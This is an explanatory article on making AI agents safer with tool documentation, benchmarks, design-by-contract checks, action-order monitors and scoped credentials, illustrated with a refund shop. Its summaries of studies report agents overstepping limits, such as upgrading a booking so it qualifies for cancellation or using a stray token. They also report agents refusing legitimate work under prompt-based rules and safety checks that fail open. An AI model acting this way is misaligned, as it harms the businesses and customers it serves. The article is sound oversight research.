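An early test found surprisingly small effects. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the documentation for public APIs and gave agents 212 tasks that used them. With no descriptions, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 64.9% to 62.4%, and the open model Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. For eight of the nine models, losing the parameter descriptions hurt performance more than losing the descriptions of what the tools do. A model can often guess a tool's purpose from its name and fields, but guessing what values a field should take is harder.

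The researchers also planted a mistake halfway through a task to see whether the agent would recover. Qwen2.5 72B lost 0.2 percentage points after a call with an empty parameter and 13 points after a call with a wrong value. An empty parameter tends to produce an error, while a wrong value can produce a plausible answer, which the agents tended to trust. These models are now old, and GPT-4o's much smaller losses suggest that stronger models recover better.

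Adding documentation can help or hurt an agent, depending on the model and the task. Lu and colleagues added or removed one kind of information at a time on a set of simulated office tasks, which changed the success rate by 6.34 percentage points on average. For 12 of the 17 kinds, the direction of the effect differed between GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Marking which arguments were required helped GPT-4o with data analysis but lowered its success rate on email tasks by 5.61 points. Stating when an agent may call the tool helped more consistently, raising GPT-4o's success rate in all three reported domains by between 0.75 and 11.25 points. Only two of the 14 datasets contain that information, so adding it looks like the easiest improvement available.

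The researchers' own system, DocsChisel, uses a language model to study an agent's failed runs and revise the documentation accordingly. The revisions nearly doubled the average success rate on held-out tasks. In the data-analysis tasks, a GPT-4o agent with the best revised documentation chose exactly the right tools 93.75% of the time but completed only 56.25% of the tasks. Even with the right tools, the agent often made mistakes in using them. DocsChisel also needs the correct outcome of each practice task, which a shop may not have.

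Huang (2026), in *SPRING-5*, shows what happens when the missing information is something nobody would guess. The benchmark has 20 tools and 344 tasks. Each tool comes with a degraded description containing one planted defect and an honest description that states the real rule. Huang, who works at the vendor Railtown AI, scores an agent by dividing the calls it is charged for by the calls a perfect solver would need. A wrong answer costs the full budget of 25 calls, so the score *C* mostly tracks how many tasks the agent fails. The benefit of a repaired description is

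gap closed = (*C*<sub>degraded</sub> − *C*<sub>repaired</sub>) / (*C*<sub>degraded</sub> − 1)

A perfect repair brings the score down to 1 and closes 100% of the gap. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, the honest descriptions closed about 98%. The automatic repairs did much worse, and their results depended on what they could read.

| What the repair method could read | Gap closed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
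| The tool's schema alone | 1.0% | −10.3% to 12.3% |
| Results of its own trial calls | 10.4% | −1.4% to 25.6% |
| Records of agents' sessions, one at a time | 12.9% | −2.8% to 32.6% |
| All the session records at once | 32.9% | 14.4% to 55.0% |
| All the session records, marked right or wrong | 58.2% | 35.2% to 79.5% |

The first three methods cannot be ranked, because the intervals are wide and two tests of an identical description could differ by more than 50%. The broad pattern still makes sense. Tidying a schema cannot add a rule that the schema never contained. Session records help because they contain traces of the agent's confusion, and knowing which sessions ended wrongly seems to help more. At the refund shop, somebody who knows that amounts are in cents should write it down. If nobody does, the shop needs records that show which refunds were wrong.

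One of Huang's examples comes from *τ-bench*, the simulated shop in which an agent offered a refund to the wrong card. Its order-lookup tool has a note that order numbers begin with a "#" symbol. When Huang deleted the note and its example, the cost score rose from 1, the ideal, to 17.4. This seems hard to reconcile with the small effects that Xiong and colleagues found, but the tests differ in what information was missing. Public APIs have names and conventions that a model can often guess. Huang chose conventions that a competent engineer would not guess, because documentation matters most for those.

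In GPT-5.6-luna's sessions with the degraded descriptions, 857 of 1,597 wrong answers (54%) were silent, meaning there was no rejected call, refusal or retry. The stronger GPT-5.6-sol was silent in 50% of its wrong answers. Huang picked defects partly for being silent, so these are not rates for ordinary work, but they show that an overseer who watches only for those signs can miss half of the failures. The stronger model also solved four of the 20 tools without any repair, so better models will guess correctly despite some poor documentation.

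### What agents still get wrong with well-specified tools

Benchmarks for customer-service agents give a rough idea of the mistakes that remain when tools have proper schemas. *CAST* (2026) describes the retail part of *τ-bench* as having 1,000 orders, 115 tasks such as returns, exchanges and cancellations, and 15 tools, seven of which can change records. A language model plays the customer. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that sends a refund to the wrong place fails the task even if it was polite to the customer.

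It also measures consistency. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimated chance that *k* attempts would all succeed is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The average over all tasks is pass^*k*. For a shop that handles 500 refunds a day, this number matters more than whether the agent can complete a refund once.

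The successors add harder conditions. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks in *τ²-bench* require the agent to refuse, and that in the telecom tasks the customer has to carry out some of the steps. *τ³-bench*, released in March 2026, adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, with some tools mentioned only in those documents. According to *τ-bench*'s makers, the best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. It reached 40% when given exactly the right documents, so finding the rule was only part of the difficulty. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The best score has doubled in nine months, but the best agents still fail about half of the tasks.

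Refunds also feature in ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 tasks in five kinds of business. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each task. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of single attempts and completing 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model with that success rate would complete only about 0.03% of tasks all 20 times. The failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks, which is useful to an overseer who can find those tasks and give them to staff. Kimi-K3 was far less predictable, succeeding in 57.4% of single attempts but completing only 17.6% of tasks all 20 times.

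An earlier analysis of 12 models, Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, sorted the failed runs by cause. In 77.5% of them, a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent never recovered. In 12.1%, a call succeeded but changed the wrong thing. These averages include some very weak models, so the mix for the best models may differ. Most failures at least left an error, but for the shop, an unrecovered error usually means that a customer is still waiting for money. The calls that changed the wrong thing include refunds sent to the wrong person.

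None of these benchmarks varies the schemas, so they can't measure how much the schemas help. They do show that clean, typed tools are not enough to make an agent do the right thing most of the time.

### The same task through an API and through a screen

Recent comparisons don't consistently show agents doing much better with an API than with a screen, where they look at an image of a program and reply with clicks and keystrokes. The API should have a large advantage if typed interfaces prevented most mistakes. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) reports tests that gave the same Gemini Flash model the same inputs and operations through an API and through a screen, on tasks from four competitions. Scores out of 100 differed by less than about four points, and the screen was ahead in two of the four competitions.

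Other results depend heavily on the tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents using either the screen or typed commands on 343 tasks in 14 applications. The screen agents passed more often, with GPT-5.4 at 75.2%, but they were slower. Claude Code took 141 seconds per task with commands, while GPT-5.4 took 288 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 622 on the screen. The agents also ran on different models and harnesses, so these differences can't be attributed to the interface alone. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found the opposite on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour commands. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, and the command-line agents took 10.7 steps per task instead of 18.6. No screen agent completed more than 11% of the tasks that involved several apps.

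Accuracy is therefore becoming a weaker reason to prefer APIs. The stronger reason is that they leave the overseer a record that software can check. An API call leaves a log entry with an order number, an amount and a reason, which a program can add up or compare with a limit. A screen agent leaves images and a list of clicks. A person can follow what happened by watching the recording, but a program can't tell that one of the clicks sent $60 without using another model to interpret it.

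*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that people can supervise agents and step in more easily when both use the same screens. That is true for a manager watching one delicate refund, but it doesn't help much with 500 refunds a day. Whether the agent uses the screen also matters less if the application keeps its own good record. *OpenComputer* checks the application's final state however the agent reached it, and a shop could do the same with its order database.

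Agents don't always use the tools they are given. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even strong screen agents used the available MCP tools on only 36.3% of tasks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with ordinary commands on a software task. Agents given MCP tools used them exclusively in only six of 21 runs, so a log kept by the tool server would have missed part of the work in the other 15. The shop can rely on such a log only if the agent has no other way to issue a refund.

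Even a complete, machine-readable log can be misinterpreted. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes an audit of 1,980 *τ-bench* runs against written policies. The program that first labelled the runs used identifiers to match each call to its result, but most runs reused identifiers, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results. This made some of the conclusions false until a second program caught the error.

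With typed calls and unique identifiers, the shop gets fewer malformed requests, and a program can search its records. But a $60 refund on the wrong customer's order looks the same in those records as a correct one. To find the mistake, a program has to compare the refund with the order and the customer's complaint, which requires rules beyond types and fields.

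## What does design by contract add to a schema?

A contract supplies the rules that a schema leaves out. It states what must hold before an operation, after it and at all times, so its rules for a refund can refer to the order, the customer and the money already returned. Programmers worked out how to write contracts decades before AI agents existed, and they made assumptions about the caller that a language model doesn't meet.

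### From Hoare's triple to Meyer's contract

The idea goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out to prove what a program does from its text alone. Programmers now write his notation like this:

{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

If the precondition *P* is true before the program *C* starts, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* is true afterwards.

Hoare's rule for assignment, the step that gives a variable a new value, lets a programmer work backwards from the result they want. Let *p* be what the customer paid, *r* the total refunded so far and *a* the new refund. The refund program replaces *r* with *r* + *a*, and the shop wants *r* ≤ *p* to hold afterwards. Putting the new value into that condition gives the precondition:

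{*r* + *a* ≤ *p*}  *r* := *r* + *a*  {*r* ≤ *p*}

If the shop has already refunded $60 on the $120 lamps, another refund of $60 meets the precondition, but one of $61 does not. The shop can derive this check from the rule it wants to keep. However, the triple covers only runs that finish, so if the payment service hangs halfway through, the shop can't use it to determine whether the customer got the money.

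Hoare wanted proofs, while Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, wanted working programmers to write such conditions next to their code. He compared a call between two pieces of software to hiring a courier. The customer hands over a package of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it across Paris within four hours. If the package is heavier, the courier owes nothing. Meyer also used invariants, which are conditions that hold for every object of a kind, such as every order, except while an operation is changing that object.

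His contracts assign the blame when something fails. Eiffel Software, the company behind Meyer's programming language Eiffel, applies the same rule to invariants.

| What fails | Example in the refund shop | Whose bug it is |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The agent asks for $90 when only $60 is left to refund | The caller's |
| Postcondition | The refund software accepts $60 and records $6 | The refund software's |
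| Invariant | Every call met its precondition, but an order has more refunded than paid | The refund software's |

This helps an overseer, who learns from the type of failure whether to look at the agent or at the payment code.

### The dispute over Ariane 5

The best-known argument for contracts comes from the crash of the first Ariane 5 on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after takeoff, with a reported loss of half a billion dollars. Its engineers had reused a guidance component from Ariane 4 unchanged. On the new rocket, a calculation overflowed (its result was too large for the space set aside for it), and the error shut the software down. In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blamed the reuse of a component that came without a statement of its assumptions.

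Ken Garlington criticised the article at length on Usenet, an early internet discussion system. A University of Bielefeld page on the accident quotes him citing the official finding that the developers had deliberately left out an available protection. They did this to limit the load on the processor, which was sensible for Ariane 4. Other critics doubted that anyone had compared the old component with the new rocket's requirements at all, in which case a contract might have gone unread. Meyer denied claiming that only contracts could have found the fault. He wrote that once people know about a bug, they can usually think of many methods that could have caught it.

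Both sides have a point. A written limit helps only if a person reads it or a program checks it, and someone would still have had to test the old component with the new rocket's figures.

One crash can't show whether contracts reduce defects in general. Experience with ordinary software may not settle the question for agents either. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most contracts in practice are simple. Researchers can test contracts more directly with agents by running the same tasks with and without the checks.

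### A contract for refunds

The shop could write its two refund rules as follows:

```
issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason)

BEFORE
  the order exists and the customer has paid for it
  amount > 0
  refunded + amount <= paid
  if refunded + amount > 200, a manager's approval is on record

AFTER
  refunded has risen by exactly amount
  the log holds the order, amount, reason and any approval

ALWAYS
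  refunded <= paid, for every order
```

The server reads `paid` and `refunded` from the order database, so the agent can't supply its own figures. The approval clause applies to the total refunded on the order, so an agent can't avoid it by splitting a $350 refund into two of $175.

| Call | Already refunded | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 on the $120 lamps | $0 | 0 + 60 ≤ 120 | Goes through |
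| The same call again | $60 | 60 + 60 ≤ 120 | Goes through |
| $90 on the lamps after one $60 refund | $60 | 60 + 90 > 120 | Refused |
| $250 on a $400 order | $0 | 250 > 200 and no approval | Refused until a manager approves |

The second result is wrong. If the harness didn't receive a reply in time and sent the call again, the shop has refunded a lamp that arrived intact, even though every clause of the contract held. The payment service's limit would not have caught the duplicate either, because the two refunds together equal the price of the order.

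The contract also needs a precondition that no earlier refund has the same case number. The harness should attach this number when the customer's complaint arrives, since a model that made up its own might choose a new one for each attempt. The first refund then succeeds and the duplicate fails. Requiring that the order belong to the signed-in customer would stop the $60 refund on somebody else's order.

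Two calls that arrive together can also get past the limit. If two agents each request $80 on the lamps, both checks may find $0 refunded so far and approve the refund, and the shop pays $160 on a $120 order. Meyer described this problem in 1992 with the example of a program that checks that a queue has room, but another program fills the queue before the first can add its item. To prevent this, the server has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

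The server can test the AFTER clauses only once the money has moved, so it can't prevent the first mistake. If the payment service reports success but the total hasn't changed, the server can still stop further refunds on that order and alert a person.

### Why a model's reply needs a check every time

Meyer wrote for programmers who could correct the calling code. He advised against testing the same condition on both sides of a call, because redundant code makes software more complex, and he saw checks on running software mainly as a debugging aid that developers could switch off. A shop can't correct its model the way a programmer corrects calling code, so if the agent requests an excessive refund today, the manager should expect it to do so again.

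Programmers who used contracts already kept such unreliable callers outside the contract. Eiffel Software's tutorial explains that contracts are not a way to catch bad user input. In a set of course slides, Gotshalks (2009) imagines a routine that requires the user to press a numeric key, and calls that requirement "wishful thinking". The program has to expect any key and turn the unreliable input into reliable input before contracts apply.

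The shop should treat a tool call from its agent like that key press. The BEFORE clauses are then ordinary input checks that run before the refund code, and they always stay on.

Weng and colleagues express this in Hoare's terms, writing that when a program calls a model, the postcondition "never holds by construction". Hoare could read the effect of *r* := *r* + *a* from the program's text, but the text doesn't determine a model's reply. The reply varies between runs, and an attacker may be able to influence it. Testing can only estimate how often the postcondition holds. An agent that handles 999 refunds in 1,000 correctly would still get one wrong every two days, on average, in a shop that makes 500 a day.

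A check restores the guarantee:

{true}  *reply* := model(*request*); stop unless *Q*(*reply*)  {*Q*(*reply*)}

The program stops whenever *Q* is false, so *Q* is true on every run that continues, whatever the model wrote. If *Q* is the precondition of `issue_refund`, the refund code can safely assume it is true. But a program must be able to evaluate *Q*. The shop's software can check whether a refund stays within what the customer paid, but not whether the lamp is broken.

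### What 496 model calls were missing

Weng and colleagues examined how often agent software has such checks by studying 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI. A call site is a place in the code where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Of the models' outputs, 48% determined what the program did next or ran as code, and 73% of those never reached a person.

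Missing checks are hard to count because they leave no trace in the code, and an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook what its author overlooked. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four AI agents that saw different things. The first read the code and described what each call had to achieve, but not how the program did it. The second saw only this description and wrote the contract that the call needed, justifying each constraint with a failure that would happen without it. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforced. The fourth compared this list with the contract. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments on the results, and those who reviewed the second agent's contracts didn't see the code either.

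The researchers also rated every constraint as prompt-only, code-checked or capability-bound, depending on what can break it. A model's mistake or an attacker's text can break a prompt-only rule, but only a bug in the check can break a code-checked one. They consider a capability-bound rule unbreakable, which is true only if the agent has no other route, such as the stray token at PocketOS.

Only 26 of 492 call sites (5.3%) satisfied their whole contract, and the typical site met a third of it. Sites whose output controlled the program did no better than the rest. Overall, 63% of the expected constraints were not fully met, even though these systems look well protected by the usual measure. Programs enforced 78% of their constraints in code or by limiting capabilities, and 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call.

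Most of the checks tested the form of a reply but not its meaning. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to check whether a user's topic is appropriate. It rejects the topic if the reply starts with "No", but approves it if the model writes "no" in lower case. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that prompts a model to check whether a tool call complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call. Five of the six routes through this check end in approval. The equivalent in the shop would be to issue refunds whenever the approval system is down.

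Developers also tended to choose weaker protection than the task called for. Where a rule needed to be capability-bound, they built it that way in 25% of cases, used a code check instead in 40% and left it to the prompt in 8%. Another 268 rules that code could easily have checked, such as the maximum length of a list, appeared only in prompts.

The 5.3% figure makes these systems look more dangerous than they are, because a site fails if it misses a single constraint, and most missing constraints do little harm. The researchers ruled out 83% of the 1,697 gaps as security threats, often because another check stopped the bad value or because the gap couldn't change what the program did with the reply. They found 114 gaps where the missing rule would have blocked or narrowed a route to harm, and traced these to 60 underlying faults. When they tried to trigger the faults, 38 produced the harmful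 behaviour. In 15 of the other 22, the model or the service running it declined to produce the bad value, so those faults might still cause harm with a different model.

They then wrote the smallest code fix that enforced the missing rule for each of the 38. Every fix stopped the original attack, and 35 also stopped a variation of it, but only 23 fixed the problem completely. Some of the remaining problems required judging meaning, which simple pattern matching can't do, and others required a proper sandbox or other infrastructure.

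The expected contracts were reconstructed, and other analysts might have written somewhat different ones. The reviewers also co-wrote the study, and they were correcting a model's work, which makes agreement easier than starting from scratch. I trust the broad contrast between 82% and 5.3% more than either number.

### Rules about the order of actions

The refund contract checks one call at a time and relies on the database to remember earlier refunds. Some policies concern the order of an agent's actions, which no order record may contain. An airline might require its agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such a rule as a formula over the list of tool calls:

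∀*c* : Cancel.  ∃*c*′ : Lookup.  *c*′ ≺ *c*  ∧  *c*′.id = *c*.id

Every cancellation *c* must follow a lookup *c*′ of the same reservation. A stricter rule requires an earlier call to confirm that the customer hasn't yet taken any of the flights. Another requires the refund amount to come from the reservation record, so that the agent can't invent it.

The Soteria system applies the rules twice. Before the agent acts, its model writes a plan in a small formal language, and an automated verifier checks every path through the plan. If a path breaks a rule, the model can revise the plan up to eight times. While the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed call with the calls made so far and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent sees the remaining steps of its plan, which helps it find another way to finish.

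One of their test cases shows why the order of steps matters. A customer asked an unguarded agent running GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown. The benchmark gave it full marks because the final database was correct. A refund agent could similarly change a purchase's status until it qualified for a refund.

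He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, and no run with Soteria broke a rule. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they scored the runs against the same rules that the monitor enforced. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The number of tasks the agent could still finish is more informative. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 4.6.

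| Tasks | Completed without a guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Files, terminals and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

On the customer-service tasks, the agent finished far more work when the rules were enforced. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. The third row is less encouraging because Soteria reduced total completions from 30.2% to 18.6%, although more of them followed the rules.

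The gains are also uncertain for weaker models. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three plan revisions, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler rule monitor, averaged 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlapped.

The monitor was needed because an agent can depart from its plan. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still broke rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks.

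Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). In their system, ContrAgent, the rule that a refund may happen only after a policy check looks like this:

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

A refund may happen only after the check. A guard that evaluates each call separately would miss a violation, because the refund and the check are both legitimate and only their order is wrong.

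Temporal logic can also express duties that come after an action. G(refund → F confirmation) requires the agent to send a confirmation at some point after every refund. The monitor can't record a violation while the session is open, since the agent might still send the confirmation. At the end of the session, the monitor reminds the agent and records a failure if no confirmation follows. The money has already gone by then, so a shop should use preconditions to prevent any mistake it can't accept.

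Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures in seven settings, including a bank and a hotel, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The procedures allowed some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
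| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model prevented most forbidden actions but also made the agent refuse a lot of legitimate work. ContrAgent avoided these refusals and took about a tenth of a millisecond per call. With a weaker agent, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer of the allowed tasks, however, since blocking bad calls doesn't help an agent make good ones.

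The same contracts did worse on recorded runs, catching 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models and 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the table. The monitor misread very little. When the researchers gave it perfect information about the most influential fact, the overall catch rate rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to behaviour that the contracts didn't cover. The 98% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how many violations the contracts would catch elsewhere. Two of the three authors also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source software.

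A monitor that sees only tool calls also can't check rules that depend on facts in the database. For a separate test based on τ-bench's successor, Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 policy rules and left out rules of this kind. The shop's payment limit depends on the order records, so the shop would need the refund contract on its server, with access to those records, as well as a monitor for the sequence of calls.

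### Who writes the contract?

Somebody has to write all these rules, and they will forget some. The shop's first draft forgot about duplicates.

The work seems manageable when the policy is already in writing. It took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three sets of tasks, which had 24, 33 and 41 rules. A language model wrote the first draft, and the researchers checked it against the policy clause by clause. For a shop that refunds $40,000 a day, a few hours of work would be a small expense. The work would take much longer if the policy existed only in the staff's heads or the software were undocumented.

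The more serious part of the objection is that contracts are incomplete, and the studies confirm this. ContrAgent's contracts missed a quarter of the recorded violations, and Soteria's rules needed corrections after the tests. But an incomplete contract is useful because each clause works on its own. The limit on total refunds blocks the $90 request even if nobody thought of case numbers.

The usual alternative is to put the policy in the prompt, where the same rules would be missing. A capable model might work out some of them, but prompts also become less reliable as they grow. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, agents with the procedure in the prompt completed 87% of allowed tasks when one or two constraints applied, but only 18% when ten or more did. With contracts, they completed 78% with one or two constraints and 100% with ten or more.

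A clause that is only partly checked may be worse than a missing one, because it gives people false confidence. In the study by Weng and colleagues, 39% of the expected constraints had a check that covered only some cases, and 15% had no check. If a shop's refund check is partial, a manager who asks whether refunds are checked would still be told "yes". It would be better to test the server with calls it should refuse, such as a duplicate, a split refund and a refund on another customer's order.

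Contracts can also block legitimate actions. ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of recorded safe runs for 19 of the 23 models, and 4.5% for the worst model. In the shop, a $10 apology payment on top of a full refund would break the rule that refunds never exceed the amount paid. Once somebody noticed the problem, the shop could record such payments as store credit.

A contract can never include some conditions, such as whether the lamp is broken, because the server has no way to check them. The server can require a photo or a record of the return before it pays. This gives the overseer something to check later, but a dishonest customer can send a photo of a different lamp.

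A contract can also become wrong without anyone editing it, as the assumptions in Ariane 4's software did when it was reused on a new rocket. Suppose the shop starts letting customers pay in three instalments, and its database records the full price as `paid` when the first instalment arrives. A customer who has paid $40 for the $120 lamps could then receive a $120 refund without breaking any clause of the contract. Whoever changes the order system needs to know that the refund contract depends on that field, and to retest the contract before the change goes live.

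## How should permissions be drawn so that a mistake stays small?

If a contract has become wrong and nobody has noticed, the agent could issue bad refunds all day. Permissions limit how much such a mistake can cost. They are attached to the agent's credential, so the shop can set them without predicting what will go wrong.

### Whose authority does an agent use?

A server that receives a request has to establish who sent it (authentication) and decide whether the sender may perform the requested operation (authorisation). A credential's scope is the set of operations and records it covers, such as refunds but not prices. Its expiry is when it stops working. Delegation means passing on part of one's own authority, as the shop's manager does by letting the agent issue refunds.

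Many people instead give an agent their own password or key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency, argues that sharing credentials creates gaps in accountability, because nobody can be sure afterwards who made a transaction. An agent that runs under an employee's account on the employee's computer causes the same problem and can also open everything the employee can.

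NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A separate identity lets the shop's manager see which refunds the agent issued and which the staff issued. The manager can also give the agent less access than any employee has, and turn off its access at night without locking out the support team.

The refund agent is an awkward case because it talks to customers but works for the shop. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of permission systems, Michael and Roesner (2026) warn that if a customer could decide what a customer-service agent may do, that customer could misuse the agent as a proxy. The shop should therefore grant the authority to pay refunds, and the customer's sign-in should only limit that authority to the customer's own orders. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway based on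 a similar principle, which identifies the user by a cryptographic signature on each message, so a customer who writes "I am the manager" gains no extra permissions.

### Issuing, checking and revoking a token

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes each step in the life of an agent's credential. Nobody has fully built the design yet, but it relies on existing standards, mainly OAuth, which lets one program act for somebody within set limits. In the shop, it would work roughly as follows.

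Before the agent starts work, a separate program called the authenticator creates a pair of keys for the refund service. The private key signs requests and never leaves the authenticator, so the model can't leak it. The service uses the public key to check the signatures. The manager then reads and signs a mandate, which states which services the agent may use, what it may do with them, which actions need fresh approval and when the mandate ends.

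When the agent wants to refund the broken lamp, the authenticator compares the request with the mandate and signs it only if the mandate covers it. The refund service then makes its own checks. The credential must exist and still be in force, the request must be meant for this service, and it must be new rather than a copy of an earlier one. The signature has to match, and the mandate has to allow the action. For a refund that needs approval, the service also looks for the manager's signature on that exact refund. If everything is in order, it issues a token like this:

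```
Issued to         refund agent, on behalf of the support team
Works at          the refund service only
Allows            refunds on order 4471, up to $200
Expires           15 minutes after issue
Usable only with  the agent's private key
```

The $200 ceiling makes the shop's approval rule capability-bound. The last line deals with theft. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A token that works only with a private key is useless to someone who finds just the token in a log file. According to NIST, organisations can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens that work at a single service.

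Revocation ends a credential early. The manager can revoke the agent's credential by hand, and in Ganesan's design the service also revokes it automatically if a counter in the requests doesn't increase, which suggests that somebody has cloned the key. A common weakness in token systems is that a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The shop's refund service handles so few requests that it can check whether each token has been revoked before paying. The operator of a service with millions of requests an hour may not want to do this, in which case giving tokens a short lifetime limits the damage.

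### Working out the reach of a credential

For a credential that moves money, the reach is easy to calculate:

reach = min(*n* × *L*, *C*, *B*)

Here *n* is the number of payments that can go out before anyone stops them, *L* is the limit per payment, *C* is any cap on the total and *B* is the account balance.

Suppose a bug in the harness makes the agent loop through the order database and issue 1,200 refunds in an hour. If the only limit is $200 per refund, the agent can pay out $240,000, six times what the shop refunds on a normal day. A daily cap of $45,000 would stop it after 225 refunds of $200 each, about 11 minutes into the loop.

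| Limits on the credential | Most the loop can pay out in its first hour |
|---|---|
| None (the finance team's master key) | Everything in the account |
| $200 per refund | $240,000 |
| $200 per refund, and a 15-minute token that nobody renews | $60,000 |
| $200 per refund, and $45,000 per day | $45,000 |
| $200 per refund, and $8,000 per hour | $8,000 |

The third row is less reassuring than it looks, because a harness normally requests a new token whenever the old one expires, and a harness with a bug will probably do the same. Expiry mainly helps with credentials people have forgotten, like the token the PocketOS agent found.

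The cap can delay refunds on busy days. After a holiday, 700 customers might ask for refunds averaging $80, or $56,000 in total. The shop would reach its $45,000 cap after 562 refunds, and the other 138 customers would have to wait until the next day or for a member of staff. At two minutes per refund, staff would need more than four and a half hours to process them. The manager could raise the cap to $60,000 in advance, but then a faulty loop could also pay out $60,000.

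An hourly cap fits the problem better, because a loop differs from a busy day mostly in speed. If the shop is open for ten hours, it refunds about $4,000 an hour on a normal day and $5,600 on the busy one. A cap of $8,000 an hour allows both but stops the loop after 40 refunds, or two minutes. The shop can add a daily cap of $60,000 and still serve every customer on the busy day. If nobody responds to the alert, the loop will restart each hour and pay out more than the $45,000 cap would have allowed, but that takes about five hours.

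A daily cap that resets at midnight would let a loop that began at 11.45 pm pay out $45,000 before midnight and another $45,000 soon after. The shop should instead cap the total refunded over the previous 24 hours. Delegation can also multiply a cap. In Ganesan's design, an agent can pass work to another agent only under a narrower mandate, so the helper can never use a service or take an action that the first agent could not. But five helpers with a $45,000 cap each could pay out $225,000 between them, so they need to share one cap.

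An agent's reach also includes the data it can read. If its credential gives it access to the whole order database, it could expose every customer's name and address, and a spending cap would not prevent that. Restricting the agent to the orders of the customer it is serving limits the exposure to that customer's data.

Kodathala's gateway shows how such limits can block legitimate work. It checks the user's role, the call's arguments and the rate of calls, and by default it refuses any tool not listed in the policy. The policy is on a separate machine, so the agent can neither read nor change it. In a simulated bank, the gateway blocked all seven calls that an attacker had prompted, along with one legitimate first-time payment. One case is too few to estimate how often this would happen, but a rule that stops unfamiliar payments will sometimes stop legitimate ones.

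### What credentials do agents carry in practice?

Short-lived tokens were still unusual in 2025. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, examined 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol. About 88% needed a credential. Some 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, which last a long time and people rarely replace, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers with API keys, 79% read the key from an environment variable, a setting on the computer where the server runs.

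These figures are rough because a language model sorted the credentials into types from each project's README file, and nobody checked the code. It could not determine the type for 26.4% of the servers. Among the rest, static credentials account for about 86% and OAuth for 14%, so the 53% may well be too low. The sample favoured popular projects, and it covers what developers published rather than what companies run. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells a product that replaces static credentials. The data are more than a year old, and the share of OAuth has probably grown since.

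Developers use static keys partly because they often have no alternative. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many of the services behind Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers don't support OAuth, so the user has to supply a long-lived key. NIST adds that such a key is often the fastest way to get a first version working. The keys then spread into public code. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

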